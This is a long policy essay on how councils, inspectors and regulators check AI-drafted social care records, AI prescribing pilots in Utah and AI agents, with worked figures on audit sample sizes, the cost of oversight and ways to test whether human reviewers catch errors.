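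Coaches can use existing material such as the National Workload Action Group's *Artificial Intelligence AI in case recording*, which comes from a project whose learning resources were tested by 22 local authorities. Peterborough council has tried using AI to do the coaching. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) describes Hey Geraldine, an assistant that council staff built from the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist. It has answered over 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes each time, or 300 hours in all. Equipment and rules change, so a handler also has to keep its answers up to date. That takes experience similar to the original therapist's, so the task suits a therapist more than a programmer.

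Stopping a tool is the task a service is least likely to practise. Suppose an update makes a transcription tool drop the word "not" from some sentences, and 300 people each file two notes a day with it. They would file 3,000 notes in a working week. If only a monthly governance meeting can suspend the tool, they could file more than 12,000 before the tool is suspended. A social worker who noticed the fault on Monday could go back to pen and paper, but that would protect only her own cases.

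### Dumfries and Galloway

Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland has spread the work over existing jobs. Stephen Morgan, who runs its social work services, described the arrangement to CELCIS in February 2026. He first showed Magic Notes to the council's heads of ICT and procurement, and he worked closely with the information governance team. Police and NHS staff were unsure whether they could take part in a recorded meeting. A frontline worker could not have settled that question, so Morgan also got approval from the local Chief Officer Group, which brings together the leaders of partner agencies.

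The council made training compulsory and trained 1,100 people, though only about 300 of them use the tool regularly. Morgan wanted people to gain confidence by watching colleagues, and was happy for sceptics to wait. Training people who don't use the tool still has some value, because managers and colleagues who rely on its notes also need to know how it goes wrong.

For the templates, the council next gave Beam, which operates Magic Notes, 10 or 20 anonymised examples of very good case notes, so that the drafts would follow the council's own best practice. Users pick a template for each conversation. Morgan said that the one for general meetings will include the weather and whether Liverpool won at the weekend, while the one for formal supervision leaves such things out. Some of the irrelevant remarks that Bruff's interviewees complained about may therefore have come from a poor choice of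 template. But in social care, a stricter template could leave out something important. An old man's remark that he has stopped watching the football may be small talk or the first sign of depression, and only somebody who knows him can tell which.

The owner of each note must edit it and then copy it into Mosaic, the council's case system. Magic Notes can't enter anything there itself, and Morgan said he would refuse to use it if it could. Bruff says other councils are thinking about automating this step, though some of his interviewees also saw the separation between the two systems as useful. Copying means that a person handles each note before it becomes official, but she can paste a page in a few seconds without reading it.

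Morgan said the first-line managers' extra checks are meant to make sure that records are personal to the child or family and don't look as though AI wrote them. This is a sensible check on stock phrases and cold language, but a weak one on accuracy, because a manager can do it by reading only the finished note. A note can be warm and natural and still record that a woman "can manage the stairs" when she needs her daughter there.

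The check may also get easier to pass over time. Morgan said that if social workers rewrite a draft inside the tool, it adapts to their style. Its drafts will then look less and less AI-written, whether or not they become more accurate, and a court or funding panel will have less reason to question them. But the Ada Lovelace researchers wanted such decision-makers to be able to identify the use of AI more easily. A council could meet both aims by editing for style and labelling the record to show that AI helped draft it.

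Asked at the webinar whether staff would grow complacent as the tools improved, Morgan replied that the system around them, including quality assurance, had to prevent it. That is a lot to ask of a first-line manager who also has a team to run. He believes the council's records have become more detailed and accurate, but he gave figures only on time, not on how many errors managers had found.

The council designed all this before there was national guidance. Morgan guessed in February that at least 25 Scottish councils were already using transcription tools. *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace, 2026) went to the chief executives of councils and NHS boards on 17 August. Early adopters often shape national policy, as Morgan pointed out, so one council's division of tasks may spread before anyone has measured how well it works.

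### Existing inspectors and a specialist safety officer

Ofsted, which inspects children's services in England, plans to give some of its existing staff more checking to do. In November 2025 it published a transparency record, *AI Writing Assistant (Social Care)*, for a tool that was still in testing. The tool suggests wording for three sections of an inspection report on a children's home. An inspector gathers written evidence and must enter her final judgement before the tool will produce any text. The tool does not draft the section that lists what the home is required to do, because Ofsted wants the inspector alone to make that judgement.

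The lead inspector and QA staff would stay the same, but Ofsted expects them to compare reports with the inspection evidence more than they may have before. When an inspector wrote the first draft herself, her colleagues could assume that each sentence came from something she had seen or read. A language model's sentence may not have such a source, so they have to check it against the evidence.

Ofsted expects several hundred uses a week if the tool goes live. Suppose there are 300, and the additional comparison takes 20 minutes each time. That comes to 100 hours a week, or nearly three full-time jobs, with no new post created to do the work. Ofsted calls its expected time savings "non-cash-releasing", which means it does not plan to turn them into budget cuts. If it keeps to that, staff can spend some of the saved writing time on the checking.

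The arrangement has two advantages over the one in Dumfries and Galloway. Ofsted's QA staff can compare a draft with evidence that the inspector wrote herself, whereas a social work manager may have only an AI summary of an AI transcript. Ofsted will also keep the AI's unedited text as version 1 and the inspector's draft as version 2, so a manager can see what the inspector changed. If she changed nothing in 40 reports in a row, the drafts may have been excellent, but the manager has a reason to ask how she checked them.

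The NHS has a specialist for part of this work. Its long-standing safety standards require an organisation that introduces health software to have a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management. This officer oversees a log of the ways the software could harm patients and approves the written case that it is safe enough to use. The supplier must have one too.

A clinical safety officer reviewing an AI transcription tool might ask how often it gets drug names wrong, who would notice and what would happen if nobody did. She does not read every patient's notes, and doctors still have to check the drug names in front of them. A council could give an experienced social worker the same role, which would be closer to what "AI handler" suggests than approving drafts all day. The role would also help where health and social care meet. Bruff noted that health regulators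 treat AI transcription tools as clinical devices, with guidance on which ones staff can use, but that social workers in clinical settings don't necessarily use those tools.

### What the English guidance asks for

Two pieces of government guidance in autumn 2026 covered oversight in English social care. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), published on 29 September, is for care providers, such as care homes and home care agencies. Providers that use AI to plan care must have a member of their care staff check each plan for accuracy.

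That makes the task clear but leaves a wide choice of reviewer. A carer who helps a resident wash every morning and a deputy manager who mostly works in the office are both arguably care staff, but the carer will notice if the plan has the resident's routine wrong and the manager may not. Accuracy is also a limited test of a care plan, because a plan may be accurate in every line and still suit almost anybody of the same age with the same illness. The department warns that there is little evidence that generative AI can create truly personalised plans.

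The department also lists auditing among the tasks that AI can speed up. An AI audit could find empty sections or missing review dates across hundreds of plans. But if a similar model wrote the plans, the audit may miss the same things that model missed. Somebody would then have to check the audit tool as well, which adds to the handler's work.

On 20 November the Department for Education published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care. The guidance is aimed mainly at councils, covers children's and adults' services, and comes with a separate quick guide for practitioners. The health department said in the announcement that the guidance sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight.

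Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, welcomed it for keeping practitioners' judgement central. She added that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". This division of the work is fair because a social worker can answer for whether a note matches her visit, but she can't test the tool for gender bias or decide how many cases her colleagues carry.

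The guidance is non-statutory, so it creates no new legal duty to provide that support. The two departments describe it as a foundation and expect to add to it. The announcement, including the ministers' comments, mentions no new checking post or money for one. Councils had told Lacey in August that they needed practical guidance on reviewing and assuring AI outputs, and help for in-house lawyers who were looking for answers. The help may matter more than the principles to a small council without a digital team.

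### Should specialists do the checking?

The argument for specialist checkers is strongest where errors are rare and scattered. Suppose a tool drops an important condition from 2% of its drafts, and 300 social workers each produce five drafts a week. Each social worker will see the fault about once every ten weeks and will probably dismiss it as bad luck, but across the service it will occur about 30 times a week. If social workers notice and report only half of these cases, a specialist who reads the log will have about 15 examples a week to take to the supplier.

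A specialist may also be more independent, because she isn't behind with the family's paperwork and has no wish to believe that the draft is fine. The social workers who spoke to the Ada Lovelace researchers were confident in their own checking but worried about their colleagues', which is a case for having somebody else check. Lacey's contributors were particularly concerned about students and newly qualified staff who use AI before they have learned to record and analyse a case. An experienced practice lead knows what a good assessment should contain, which a beginner may not.

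But the specialist was not at the visit, so she depends on the transcript, if the council has kept it, and can't add anything the tool did not record. If she rewrites the note to make it clearer, she may introduce a mistake the social worker would never have made. This is a serious objection to letting specialists approve records in place of the people who made the visits.

This is a weaker objection to having specialists at all, because a specialist can get the missing facts from someone else. She can ring the social worker and ask how the woman gets upstairs when her daughter is out. She can also notice, without having met the family, that one team never changes a draft or that the tool does worse with a certain accent.

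Specialists can also make frontline checking worse, if social workers leave the hard part to the specialists and the specialists assume that someone who was there has already checked the facts. Lacey's contributors insisted that accountability must stay with the professional, and that services should build review, challenge, amendment and sign-off into the work instead of assuming they happen. In practice, that probably means the social worker approves every record and the specialist checks only some of them against the source material.

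A different job title alone does not make a specialist independent. If she works for the manager who bought the tool and promised that it would save money, she may find it awkward to report that the drafts need an hour's checking. A practice or QA team that reports to the head of social work would be freer to say so, but it would still need technical colleagues to explain why a fault keeps coming back.

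It is uncertain how the public would feel about a specialist doing the checking. Jed Meers of the University of York surveyed carers and found that they strongly disliked unchecked drafts. He gave each carer one of three accounts of a care assessment. In one the social worker took notes by hand, in another she checked an AI summary, and the third did not mention a check. None had a specialist doing the checking, and carers might be less reassured by a check from somebody who had never met the person being assessed.

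### Who pays for the checking?

Morgan said from the start that Dumfries and Galloway was not using AI to save money. He accepts that a social worker may sometimes spend as long correcting an AI draft as writing the record herself. That is easier to accept when no one has already committed the expected time savings to other uses.

Other councils have promised them. Bruff's team spoke to social workers at one that had bought a transcription tool to reduce its backlog. Staff there got through many more cases but were disappointed to still be working very long hours. In some places, junior managers set weekly targets for how many people each social worker had to see now that she had the tool. Lacey's contributors feared that pressure for savings would lead councils to rush tools into use before thinking through the legal, ethical and practice questions. They also observed that time savings are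 easier to demonstrate than effects on wellbeing or fairness, so business cases will tend to focus on hours saved.

The savings could cover the cost of checking if they are as large as councils report. According to the health department, a pilot in Swindon cut the average time to write up a Care Act assessment, which decides what support an adult needs, from four hours to one and a half. A council that writes 1,000 assessments a year would save 2,500 hours at that rate.

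| Use of the time | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Writing time saved on 1,000 assessments | 2,500 |
| Line managers spend 15 extra minutes on each assessment | 250 |
| QA staff compare 100 assessments with their transcripts, at 90 minutes each | 150 |
| Staff keep the error log, coach colleagues and deal with the supplier | 100 |
| Time left over | 2,000 |

Apart from the Swindon saving, these figures are invented. In this example, oversight uses a fifth of the saved time, which still leaves the council with a large net saving. But the tool saves social workers' time while giving managers and QA staff more to do, so somebody has to transfer money or posts from social work to management and QA. If the finance department has already taken all 2,500 hours out of the budget, the managers will have to find 250 hours within their existing working hours.

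The Swindon figures also need some caution. The department doesn't specify whether the hour and a half includes the social worker's check of the draft. The pilot also cut the average assessment conversation from an hour and a half to 30 minutes. Some of that reduction may be because social workers no longer have to stop and type, but it is a large cut to the part of the job that the tools are supposed to protect. If a shorter conversation leaves out a question about how someone manages at night, a reviewer won't find the answer in the record.

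Worcestershire County Council is considering replacing staff with software more directly. Citing the BBC, Eichler (2026) reported on 17 November in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* that the council was consulting on cutting the equivalent of 22 full-time roles in children's and adult social care. AI would take on the administrative work. Social workers would use a transcription tool called Beam Notes, which could free 20% to 30% of their time. The council could still change the proposal.

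Unison, the public services union, called the roles "critical to safeguarding". Adam Kent, the council's deputy leader, said AI was a way to transform services, not remove staff, and would improve productivity and accuracy. The council faces a £98 million budget gap next year and plans to cut the equivalent of 100 jobs in total, so money probably played a part.

Whether the tool can make up for the lost roles depends on what the 22 people do. Software can do much of the work of someone who mainly types up minutes, but it is a poor replacement for an administrator who rings a school when a report hasn't arrived or notices that two children's files have the same date of birth. Such administrators already check records, although they aren't called AI handlers.

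If social workers have to absorb all of the work, they must fit it into the 20% to 30% of their time that they save. Replacing 22 full-time colleagues would take all the time saved by between 73 and 110 full-time social workers. The county may well employ more than that, which would leave some hours spare. But before settling the budget, the council would have to set aside some of those hours for checking the drafts.

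## How should a service decide what to check and test whether checking works?

Suppose a council sets aside 100 hours a month to check 1,000 AI-drafted records. Staff could spend six minutes on each record, which is long enough to read a summary but not a transcript. Or they could compare 66 records with their transcripts, spending an hour and a half on each, and leave the other 934 unread. The better choice depends on which errors the council most needs to find and whether it must find them before anyone acts on the record.

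### Every record, the riskiest ones or a random sample

A reviewer who checks every record before anyone uses it can correct errors in time to help the person concerned. This suits outputs that could do serious harm straight away, such as a letter stopping a benefit. But a reviewer with six minutes per record won't find an omission that takes 40 minutes of transcript to spot, and one who sees 950 error-free records a month will come to expect the next to be error-free too. She also can't see patterns that only appear across hundreds of files, such as a model that makes women seem less disabled than men.

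Checking by risk means giving more time to records that are more likely to be wrong, or that would do more harm if they were. A council might choose visits with an interpreter, poor recordings and assessments that lead to a cut in care. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 records contain a serious error, and 30 of those are among the 200 records that the council rates as high risk. In the same 100 hours, staff can spend half an hour on each of the 200. But nobody checks the other 800 records, which include 20 with serious errors, so if an update creates a new fault in records of routine visits, reviewers won't see it. Managers could also overestimate the overall error rate, because 15% of the checked records contain a serious error, compared with 5% of all records.

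In a random sample, every record has the same chance of selection, so the share of errors in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in all the records. Staff can also come across faults that nobody had thought to look for. But the method does little for the individuals whose records contain errors. A random 66 records would contain about three of the 50 errors, so about 47 would stay on file.

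For this reason, checking a sample afterwards mainly protects people whose cases come later. If an auditor finds that the tool drops conditions such as "if my daughter's here", and the supplier fixes the fault, next month's 1,000 people benefit. Someone whose record went wrong this month benefits only if the auditor happened to pick her file or the council searches old records for the same fault. By then a funding panel may already have decided her care.

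| Method | What reviewers can find | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every record, before use | Errors visible in a single record, in time to correct them | Errors that take longer to find than the time allowed, and patterns across records |
| The riskiest records | More errors for each hour of work | Faults in places where nobody expected them |
| A random sample, afterwards | The overall error rate and unexpected faults | Most of the individual errors |

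A service can combine the three. The social worker checks every draft of her own visits, and a manager takes a second look at the high-risk ones. QA staff also check a small random sample of all records, including those the risk rule treats as safe, because the council would otherwise have no way to find out if the rule is wrong.

### How many records does an audit need?

If a share *p* of records contain a serious error and an auditor picks *n* at random from a much larger number, the chance that the sample includes at least one error is:

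**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

A monthly audit of 20 records is easy to fit in, but it can easily miss serious errors. If 2% of records contain one, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.98 to the power of 20, or 67%, so in about two months out of three the manager can truthfully report that the audit found nothing. Even if 14% of records were wrong, about one audit in twenty would find no errors.

The table shows how quickly the necessary sample grows as errors become rarer. The last column assumes that the auditor recognises 60% of the errors in the cases she checks.

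| Share of records with a serious error | Chance that a sample of 20 includes one | Records needed for a 95% chance of including one | Records needed for a 95% chance of recognising one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 59 | 99 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 | 249 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

Auditors miss errors for the same reasons as other reviewers. At a 2% error rate, an auditor who checks 20 records a month has a 33% chance of finding at least one error if she recognises every error she sees, but a 21% chance if she recognises 60% of them. If she has only the finished record and the typical error is an omission, her chance may be close to zero however many records she reads. A council in this position would gain more from giving her the transcripts than from doubling the sample.

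A sample of 299 records is enough to show that errors exist but too small to estimate the error rate precisely. If an auditor finds three errors in 299 records, her best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. With a range that wide, she couldn't tell whether a new version of the tool had halved the error rate.

Small councils can deal with this in two ways. The first is to combine a year's audits. Auditing 20 records a month gives 240 a year, which are 99% likely to include at least one error if the error rate is 2%. But a fault that began in January might not be found until the autumn, after it has affected hundreds of people. The second is to pool results with other councils that use the same tool, provided they all count errors in the same way. Fifteen councils that each audit 20 records a month would have 300 between them every month.

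An average error rate can also hide a higher rate in a small group. If one visit in twenty involves an interpreter, a random sample of 300 will include only about 15 such visits. A council that suspects the tool does badly with interpreted conversations should draw a separate sample of them. If the tool gets 10% of these wrong, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one error.

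### Utah's staged pilots

A service can also start by checking everything and check less as evidence builds. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule so that a company can test an AI product, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which adults can get acne treatments through an app from Nolla Health without visiting a doctor. The system examines photographs of the face and clinical information, and can prescribe only approved creams and other topical treatments. Nolla is a private company, but a council or benefits office could reduce its checks in the same way.

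For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them each day. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week. The pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027.

The number of patients determines how much evidence is available, but the decision to advance a tool should depend on the results. Utah accepts this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a tool must ordinarily reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it, and that it does not advance if it misses a benchmark.

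Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. That is encouraging, but a state official would also need to know why clinicians disagreed in the remaining cases and how varied all the cases were. Preferring a slightly milder cream is a different kind of disagreement from thinking the patient doesn't have acne. And if nine in ten patients would get the same cream from any doctor, a program that recommended it to everyone would reach 90% agreement.

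A hundred patients is also a small sample. If physicians find no serious errors among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without a serious error, it could still be about 0.6%. A severe reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing among 500 patients. That may be acceptable for an acne cream that the patient can stop using, but it would be too low for a drug that controls someone's heartbeat.

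Utah has already tightened the thresholds for an earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. At first Doctronic could move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but the office now requires 250 within each group of medicines. The new rule is better because, under the old one, 200 of the 250 could have been for common blood pressure tablets and only three for some rarer group, whose advance check would have ended after those three. The office also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

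According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the US law firm Dinsmore, reviewers then check a random sample of about 10% of renewals. At that stage, a wrong renewal has about a one in ten chance of being reviewed, and only after the system has sent it to the pharmacy. Pharmacists can still refer a doubtful renewal to a physician, which may protect an individual patient better.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports with separate agreement rates for requests the system accepts and requests it denies. Suppose physicians review 950 acceptances and 50 denials, and disagree with ten of the acceptances and 25 of the denials. Overall agreement is 96.5%, but agreement on denials is only 50%. The ten disputed acceptances may matter more, because a patient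 who wrongly gets a drug may take it, while one who is wrongly refused can ask a doctor.

### What evidence should permit the next step?

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter objecting to the Doctronic pilot and recommending its suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also complained about how late it had learned of the agreement. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot, which it considered already safe because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The department promised that the system would have to show consistent safety before each new phase, and invited the board to examine the agreement rates.

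This answer relies on the physicians' agreement both as the safeguard and as the evidence for removing it. A physician who has approved 200 sound renewals in a row may start approving the rest while barely looking at them. Agreement then rises, and the system qualifies for lighter checking because the checking has got worse. The department has every disagreement analysed and scored for risk, which is good practice, but this can't catch errors that physicians miss, because those errors produce no disagreement.

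Before a service moves from approving outputs in advance to reviewing them afterwards, it should have evidence about its reviewers as well as its system. Some cases should go to a second clinician who doesn't know what the system recommended. The service needs enough cases from every group that matters, including people with different skin tones if the system works from photographs of skin. It should also know how quickly a wrong output does harm. Daily review is reasonable if a patient can stop using a cream the next day, but it would be a poor choice for stopped benefit payments, because a claimant may miss her rent in the meantime.

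Before a service moves from reviewing every case to reviewing a sample, it should know whether the daily reviews led to corrections in time and what happened to patients afterwards, including those whose prescriptions nobody questioned. It should base the sample size on the error rate it wants to detect. A 10% sample is 100 cases in a service with 1,000 a month, but only five in a service with 50.

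The service should also have a rule for when to return the system to full review, which could be after a new version of the model, a serious error or a new type of patient. In Nolla's case, the state may need the company's consent, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to the safety protocol. The office can end the pilot at any time, which gives it a strong bargaining position, but ending a pilot is a bigger step than asking for two more months of daily reviews.

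### Testing the reviewers

The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds, as airport security does with fictional threats in X-ray images. A council could take real drafts and delete a condition, swap two names or add a symptom that nobody mentioned. It would tell staff that it plants errors but not when, and the software would have to stop anyone from filing an altered draft. Some of the test drafts should contain no errors, because otherwise a reviewer who changes everything would get a perfect score.

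A team can also use planted errors to estimate roughly how many real errors it misses. Suppose it finds 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and 30 real ones in the same period. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, there were about 50 real errors, and the team missed about 20. With only 20 planted errors the estimate is imprecise, because the team's true detection rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The team will also underestimate how many real errors it misses if the planted ones are easier to spot, as an invented suicide threat is than a missing clause about the stairs. A council can reduce this problem by planting copies of errors from its own log, though the log contains only errors that somebody noticed.

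In a blind second review, another person checks the same record without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors, the second finds 25, and 15 of the errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, which suggests that she finds about half of all errors. Since she found 25, there were probably about 50 in total. The two reviewers found 40 between them, so they probably missed about ten. This calculation assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. If neither has the transcript, both will miss the same omissions, and the estimate will be too low. Where the reviewers disagree, somebody has to go back to the source to see who was right.

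A third test is to have staff record their own judgement before they see the AI output. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which this order improved decisions, but the trial with doctors that Neely reported found no improvement, and teams in Douglas County who worked this way hardly used the score. Even if the practice doesn't improve decisions, it lets a service measure how the AI changes them. Suppose officers decide 200 old cases with known answers, and get 140 right alone and 150 right after seeing the AI's suggestion. They might have corrected 30 wrong answers after seeing the suggestion and changed 20 right answers to wrong ones. A manager needs to see those 20 new errors as well as the net gain of ten.

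When the output is a summary of a conversation, the social worker has no first decision to record. She could instead write down the three most important things she learned on the visit before she opens the draft, then check that the draft includes them. This would take a minute or two and would directly test for omissions.

Override rates are the easiest measure to collect, because the software can count them, but also the easiest to misread. The three imaginary offices in the table each handle 1,000 AI outputs and override 20 of them, a rate of 2%.

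| | Wrong outputs from the AI | Wrong outputs that staff correct | Right outputs that staff spoil | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Office B | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Office C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Nobody could tell Offices A, B and C apart by their override rates, even though A's reviewers are perfect, B's miss nine errors in ten, and C would do better with no reviewers. Ordering staff to override more often wouldn't help. As Green points out, official guidance has treated frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated, but a good deal of research finds that people's overrides tend to make decisions worse.

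A change in the override rate is more informative than its level. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) recommends that senior staff investigate if overrides suddenly drop. The software may have improved, or staff may have had their caseloads raised or been told off for disagreeing with it. Green suggests comparing override rates by race. If officers overrule a low risk score more often for black defendants than for white ones, something is wrong with the officers or the score that reviewing any single case would not reveal.

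### Green's case for evidence before use

Most of these tests take place after a service has started using a system, but Green wants much of the testing done beforehand. Green argues that people mostly can't do what human oversight policies require of them, and that these policies still make doubtful systems look safe, so agencies adopt software they would otherwise have had to reject.

Green's example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that may not change any. A court that doubts the score's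 accuracy should keep it from judges until it improves, instead of providing it with a list of warnings.

Green's alternative puts the burden of proof on the agency, at least for high-stakes uses, and has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report to show that the system is suitable and that people can oversee it. The agency first asks whether the use is acceptable at all, since some uses may violate rights however accurate the software is. It then considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the system has performed in open and rigorous tests. Software may take most of the decision if little judgement is needed and the system is trustworthy. People should decide alone if much judgement is needed and the system is untrustworthy. They should also decide alone by default in mixed cases, where the agency may add the system only if experiments show that it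 improves their decisions.

To find out whether checking works, experiments test the person and the system together. Members of the public try the system in a laboratory first, because they are easy to recruit and can expose obvious problems. The professionals who would use it take part next. Before buying a thousand licences for an AI transcription tool, for example, a council would have to show that social workers find the omissions in the tool's drafts. The agency must also plan how to keep monitoring its reviewers after the launch.

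In the second stage, the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the report. Green's model for local government is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council publishes the departments' reports and discusses them at an open meeting.

Green assumes that oversight fails unless somebody proves otherwise. That is a sensible rule for deciding who should provide evidence, but it is too pessimistic as a prediction, given the encouraging results from child protection in Allegheny and Northampton counties. Those results came from particular offices, though, and Green's point is that a council can't assume its own staff would do as well. Testing on members of the public first may also mislead, since the civil servants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's Dutch experiments behaved differently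 from the public.

### "Rethinking the Loop"

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban wrote their report on US public benefits for two advocacy organisations, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. They draw on Green but are more hopeful about human oversight. They cite Green's paper to support the claim that oversight improves outcomes and limits bias, but the paper argues nearly the opposite. Later they describe the research more cautiously and admit that nobody yet knows what training reviewers need.

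Their most useful proposal is to check individual decisions and the whole system separately. They give the example of software that regularly underestimates the home care needs of people with cerebral palsy. Caseworkers could correct each assessment by hand, but all of them would have to notice every error, so someone with more authority should correct the software. To do this, senior staff need reports from caseworkers, technical advisers who don't work for the supplier, and a dashboard that shows unusual changes, such as a surge in one type of letter.

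They also want claimants involved while an agency is still deciding whether AI is the right answer to its problem. Claimants would be paid for their time, get help with technical documents and be able to demand information from agencies and contractors. Involving them would be fair and would also improve the checking. When software matches records from different databases, a claimant knows at once if a record belongs to somebody else, while an official may have no reason to doubt the match.

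The report says that oversight will use up some of the savings agencies hope for, and that staff numbers should rise with the number of AI decisions. It advises an agency that can't afford oversight in the long run to be extremely cautious about adopting the system. If checks fall behind and delay decisions, the agency should consider presuming that people qualify.

That presumption would move the cost of a backlog from claimants to the agency, which would then have a strong reason to hire more reviewers. Suppose 1,000 claims worth $400 a month are waiting for review, and 800 of the claimants are entitled to the money. Paying everybody would mean $80,000 a month in wrong payments, compared with $320,000 a month withheld from people who are owed it if the agency pays nobody. But somebody has to decide in advance what happens to the other 200 claimants. Dutch families were ruined when the tax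 office demanded childcare payments back, so the presumption would need a rule that honest claimants can keep what they received.

### Cost, delay and the performance of unaided staff

Few councils have the staff or statisticians to run a laboratory experiment like the Los Angeles study of benefits advice, which needed 125 caseworkers and a prepared set of questions. But many councils buy the same few products, so one national study could serve most of them, and each council could then run a small test of its own. Testing can also be cheap compared with not testing. A trial on a few hundred files, checked against employers' pay records, would have shown that Robodebt's averaging produced false debts. Officials who were prepared to hide legal advice might have hidden the trial as well, which is a good argument for Green's second stage, where the evidence becomes public.

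Delaying a new system to test it can also harm people. Suppose staff make serious errors in 10% of 1,000 decisions a month, and the system would cut that to 6%. Six months of testing would mean 240 more people with a wrong decision. If the system would instead raise the rate to 14%, the same delay would spare 240 people. Nobody knows before the test whether the system will reduce errors, so the strength of this objection depends on how good the early evidence looks and how easily the service can undo mistakes. Utah's first stage is a reasonable compromise where each output takes only a few minutes to check, because patients get the treatment while the evidence comes in.

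Suppliers update their models, sometimes every few months, so a year-long study may describe a version no longer in use. A service could keep a fixed set of recordings and cases with known answers, and run every new version on them before staff use it. This test takes days instead of months. It would not show whether staff had become worse at catching the new version's mistakes, so the service would also need to repeat some of the reviewer tests.

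The hardest objection to Green's scheme is that it requires proof that software works but not that existing practice does. When the case for the software is mixed, staff carry on alone and nobody has to prove that they do the work well. But the Los Angeles caseworkers did worse on average without help than with even the worst chatbots, so an agency that tests only the software may protect a bad routine.

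Green partly answers this, because the experiments would compare people who use the system with people who don't, and so would also measure how unaided staff perform. Green also rejects the idea that the only alternative to an algorithm is to change nothing. An agency could instead hire more staff, simplify its rules or write clearer guidance. The caseworkers in Los Angeles might have gained as much from being allowed to open the manual as from the chatbot. A fair test would include that option. It would also record who gets the wrong answers as well as how many there are, because a chatbot that raises average accuracy can still mislead staff on easy questions.

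### When an AI agent takes many steps

Scores and drafts have no effect until somebody reads them, but an AI agent carries out a series of steps, and later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, a tenant might email a council to report that she has moved. The agent finds her record, changes the address, recalculates her housing support, writes to her and closes the task. If it opens the record of another tenant with the same name, every later step will use the wrong record, and a reviewer who compares the letter with that record will find that they match.

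Small error rates add up over the steps of a task, as they do over the statements in a summary. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 18% of 20-step tasks will contain at least one error. Some agents will catch and fix their own mistakes, which lowers that figure. But a wrong record at the first step can do more damage than 20 unrelated slips.

Approving every step is seldom practical. Suppose an agent handles 300 tasks a day with ten steps each. At 30 seconds a step, reviewing them all would take 25 hours of staff time a day, and reviewers would soon start approving steps without reading them. Reviewing only the two steps in each task that are hard to undo, such as changing a payment and sending a letter, would take five hours. The other steps can go ahead without approval, as long as the council can reverse them and keeps a log that the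 agent can't alter.

An auditor should also follow whole tasks, from the first email to the last letter, instead of sampling individual steps. Twenty steps picked at random from different tasks may all look correct, because a recalculation can be right for the record the agent opened even if it opened the wrong one. At a 2% error rate, she still needs 149 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one that went wrong, and each takes longer to check than a single document. The timing of audits also matters more with an agent. A weekly audit would begin after this agent had completed 1,500 tasks, and if a fault affected all changes of address, most of the damage would already be done. An automatic limit, such as a pause when payment changes rise to twice their usual number, would act sooner than any auditor could.

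Before Doctronic's system renews a prescription, it has to verify the medicine, ask about side effects, check for interactions and allergies, and assess whether the treatment still works. A physician who sees only the recommendation to renew can't tell whether the patient understood the question about allergies, so the physician needs the conversation to judge the renewal properly. The system must also hand the case to a person when information conflicts or the case is too complex, and Utah treats such a handover as the tool working correctly. Handovers help only with problems that the system detects, so an audit should include tasks that it completed without asking for help.

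The person who notices a problem must also be able to stop the next step. LOTI's *5 design hacks for AI-enabled public services* describes a hypothetical safeguarding system that misreads a social worker's routine notes and marks a family's case as urgent, which triggers an investigation. The social worker sees the mistake, but only a manager can reverse the change, and the manager is in meetings all afternoon. The investigators ring the family before anyone can stop them. LOTI advises councils to begin with AI that assists staff, and to test automation only after they have learned how the AI behaves. Here, the council could have tested the escalation on old cases, or had the system suggest it to the social worker and wait for her answer.

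## Who answers when a check fails, and what can the person affected do?

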